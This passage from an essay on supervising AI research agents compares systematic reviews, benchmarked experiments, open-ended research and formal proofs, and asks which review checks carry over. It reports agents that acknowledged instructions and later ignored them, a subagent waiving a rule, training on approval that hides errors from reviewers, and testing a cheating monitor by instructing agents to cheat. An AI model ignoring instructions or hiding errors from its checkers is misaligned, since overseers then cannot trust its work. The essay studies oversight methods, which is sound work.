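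Nobody has run that pilot. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the interviews could not detect ignorance. Auditors could tell which was true by also interviewing people who had no part in the work, who should do badly if the interviews can detect ignorance.

Their evidence that understanding is declining comes from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human review comments per line of code fell to 36 per cent of its earlier level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code. If reviewers had written as many comments as before, the rate would have dropped to about 35 per cent. The data are therefore consistent with reviewers putting the same effort into far more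 code. Each line would still get less attention, but comments are only a rough measure of understanding.

An audit also can't show that the research is right. Under the grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension, though auditors should mention them. Someone could pass by explaining exactly how the Toronto agent concluded that no detector was possible, without noticing that the conclusion did not follow.

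### Four kinds of research

| | Systematic review | Experiment with a benchmark | Open-ended research | Formally proved mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed question | Yes, in the protocol | Yes, raise the score | A broad aim that the work itself refines | Yes, a formal statement |
| Bounded evidence | Mostly, the existing studies | Yes, the test results | No, each experiment adds more | Yes, the proof |
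| Separable steps | Yes, with a readable result each | Yes, from proposal to score | Partly, since results change earlier choices | Yes, line by line |
| Existing expert answer | Usually, with errors | A score to beat, but no single right method | Only if someone has done the study and not published it | Not needed |
| Cost of checking | 90 to 1,120 hours for 60 studies | Minutes of computing, plus checks on the benchmark | Days of an expert's time per paper | Little computing, plus a careful reading of the statement |

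Formal proof is the easiest to supervise because the mathematician or the AI writes the proof in a language that a program such as Lean can check step by step. Bowkis and colleagues cite examples of AI systems producing persuasive but false proofs in ordinary prose, which such a program would reject. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which have no negatives, so a familiar-looking statement may not mean what it appears to. People also have to judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

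Benchmarked experiments have a similar weakness on a larger scale. The score is easy to compute, but someone has to decide whether it measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from training against a single benchmark did not generalise, so they used several and kept one hidden.

### The argument for transfer

Most research projects include something like a review. The agents in both Kirgis's and Chen's experiments began by searching the literature and taking ideas from it. When Chen and colleagues removed that stage from a run on flattery, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence that a poor search can harm an experiment. In the main runs on flattery, 98 per cent of the methods used one technique that the agents took from earlier work, so a mistake in their shared survey could have affected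 nearly all of the methods.

Researchers also have to weigh studies against each other, and Bowkis and colleagues consider this one of the most dangerous steps to automate. Suppose ten experiments each estimate an effect with a standard error of 1. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 0.32. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, because the experiments share an assumption or because the same AI model designed them all, the standard error is

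√((1 + 9 × 0.3) ÷ 10) = 0.61

The confidence interval should be nearly twice as wide, and checking the individual experiments would not reveal this. Reviewers already know one form of the problem, so they link papers about the same trial before pooling results. They have much less practice with assumptions that whole groups of studies share.

Sampling needs items to draw from, adjudication needs two answers to compare, and blind comparison needs judges who don't know who produced which answer. Open-ended research can provide all of these without a protocol, at least for some of its claims. Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing supervision on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, and on research that people completed after the model's training cutoff. A review that its team has finished but not yet published fits both descriptions.

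### The argument against

No reference standard exists for choosing a question or judging novelty. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The two screeners in Shemilt and colleagues' review disagreed about as often as the committees on the papers they opened, but screeners can usually settle a dispute by rereading the criteria, whereas referees have no such text for deciding whether an idea is interesting.

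The other objection is that experiments on reviews mostly test honest mistakes, and a method that finds a misread table may fail against a system that misleads its checkers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training an agent on human approval can make it harder to check even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and its reviewers notice 80. If training removes nine tenths of the errors that reviewers notice and none of the others, the agent then makes 28 errors, and reviewers notice only 8, or 29 per cent. The research has improved, but its reviewers still miss 20 errors and have more reason to trust it.

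This criticism is fair for experiments that use an ordinary model and wait for its mistakes. It is weaker against using reviews as a testbed, since researchers can instruct an AI to hide errors in a review as easily as in any other work.

I find the objection about questions and novelty more serious, because it concerns parts of research that a review team has usually finished before the AI starts.

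 The scientists behind *Into the Unknown* had to fix the direction of the work themselves before anyone could grade it.

### Which lessons carry over

Writing down the criteria first carries over wherever someone can fix the question in advance. The frozen descriptions in Chen's experiment and the conditions in Lee's both serve as protocols. In open-ended work, an agent can record before each experiment what result would make it drop the idea, but this helps only if software or a person holds the agent to it. Kirgis and colleagues asked for 48 hours of exploration before any writing but let a subagent waive the rule. Their agents also acknowledged instructions at first and later ignored them.

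Random sampling carries over to open-ended research if there is a complete list to sample from and errors are fairly common. A laboratory can list its experiments and code changes. But if 22 random audits find no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 13 per cent. If one mistake could overturn a conclusion, checkers should start with the results that the conclusion depends on most, as in a sensitivity analysis of a review.

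Adjudication works for questions of fact, such as whether a number in the paper matches the log. Lee's results suggest that this check would catch many bad papers, and it doesn't require judging whether the research is important. For questions of taste, a panel can report how its members split, but a casting vote would only hide the disagreement.

Blind comparison carries over if the judges can't recognise the AI's work by its appearance. Disguising the AI's work would have been difficult with Kirgis's papers. The one on personas cited 16 sources and had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' paper cited 52 and had 15 figures. Judges could instead compare short research plans or tables of results in a common format, although they then wouldn't be assessing the quality of the writing.

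In open-ended research, even more than in a review, an agent can score well on each step and still produce poor work. Kirgis's agents handled the code, the computing and the literature search competently, but their graders rejected the resulting papers. Step-by-step checks carry over only if somebody also judges the work as a whole.

Scoring an agent against an existing human answer carries over only if people have already done the same study and not published it. Even then, the human paper can serve as a comparison but not as an answer key, because an agent may reach a sound result by a different route. These unpublished studies would also allow sandwiching experiments on research, with the original authors as the experts.

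Of the methods used in systematic reviewing, measuring what was missed carries over worst to open-ended research. A review team can sample the rejected records, but there is no list of the experiments an agent never thought of. The closest substitute is to ask the original authors which approaches they considered and count how many the agent also considered. Kirgis's graders said the agents' first ideas resembled their own, so the agents might have scored well on this measure for both papers, but it would not have shown that they gave up on those ideas too early.

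Planting known errors carries over to every kind of research in the table, and it is the most direct way to measure how much a checker misses. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with an agent's help. Chen and colleagues could test their cheating monitor in the same way, by instructing some agents to cheat and counting how many the monitor catches. The result would apply only to the kind and skill of cheating that the instructions produced, so testers would have to repeat the exercise as models improve.
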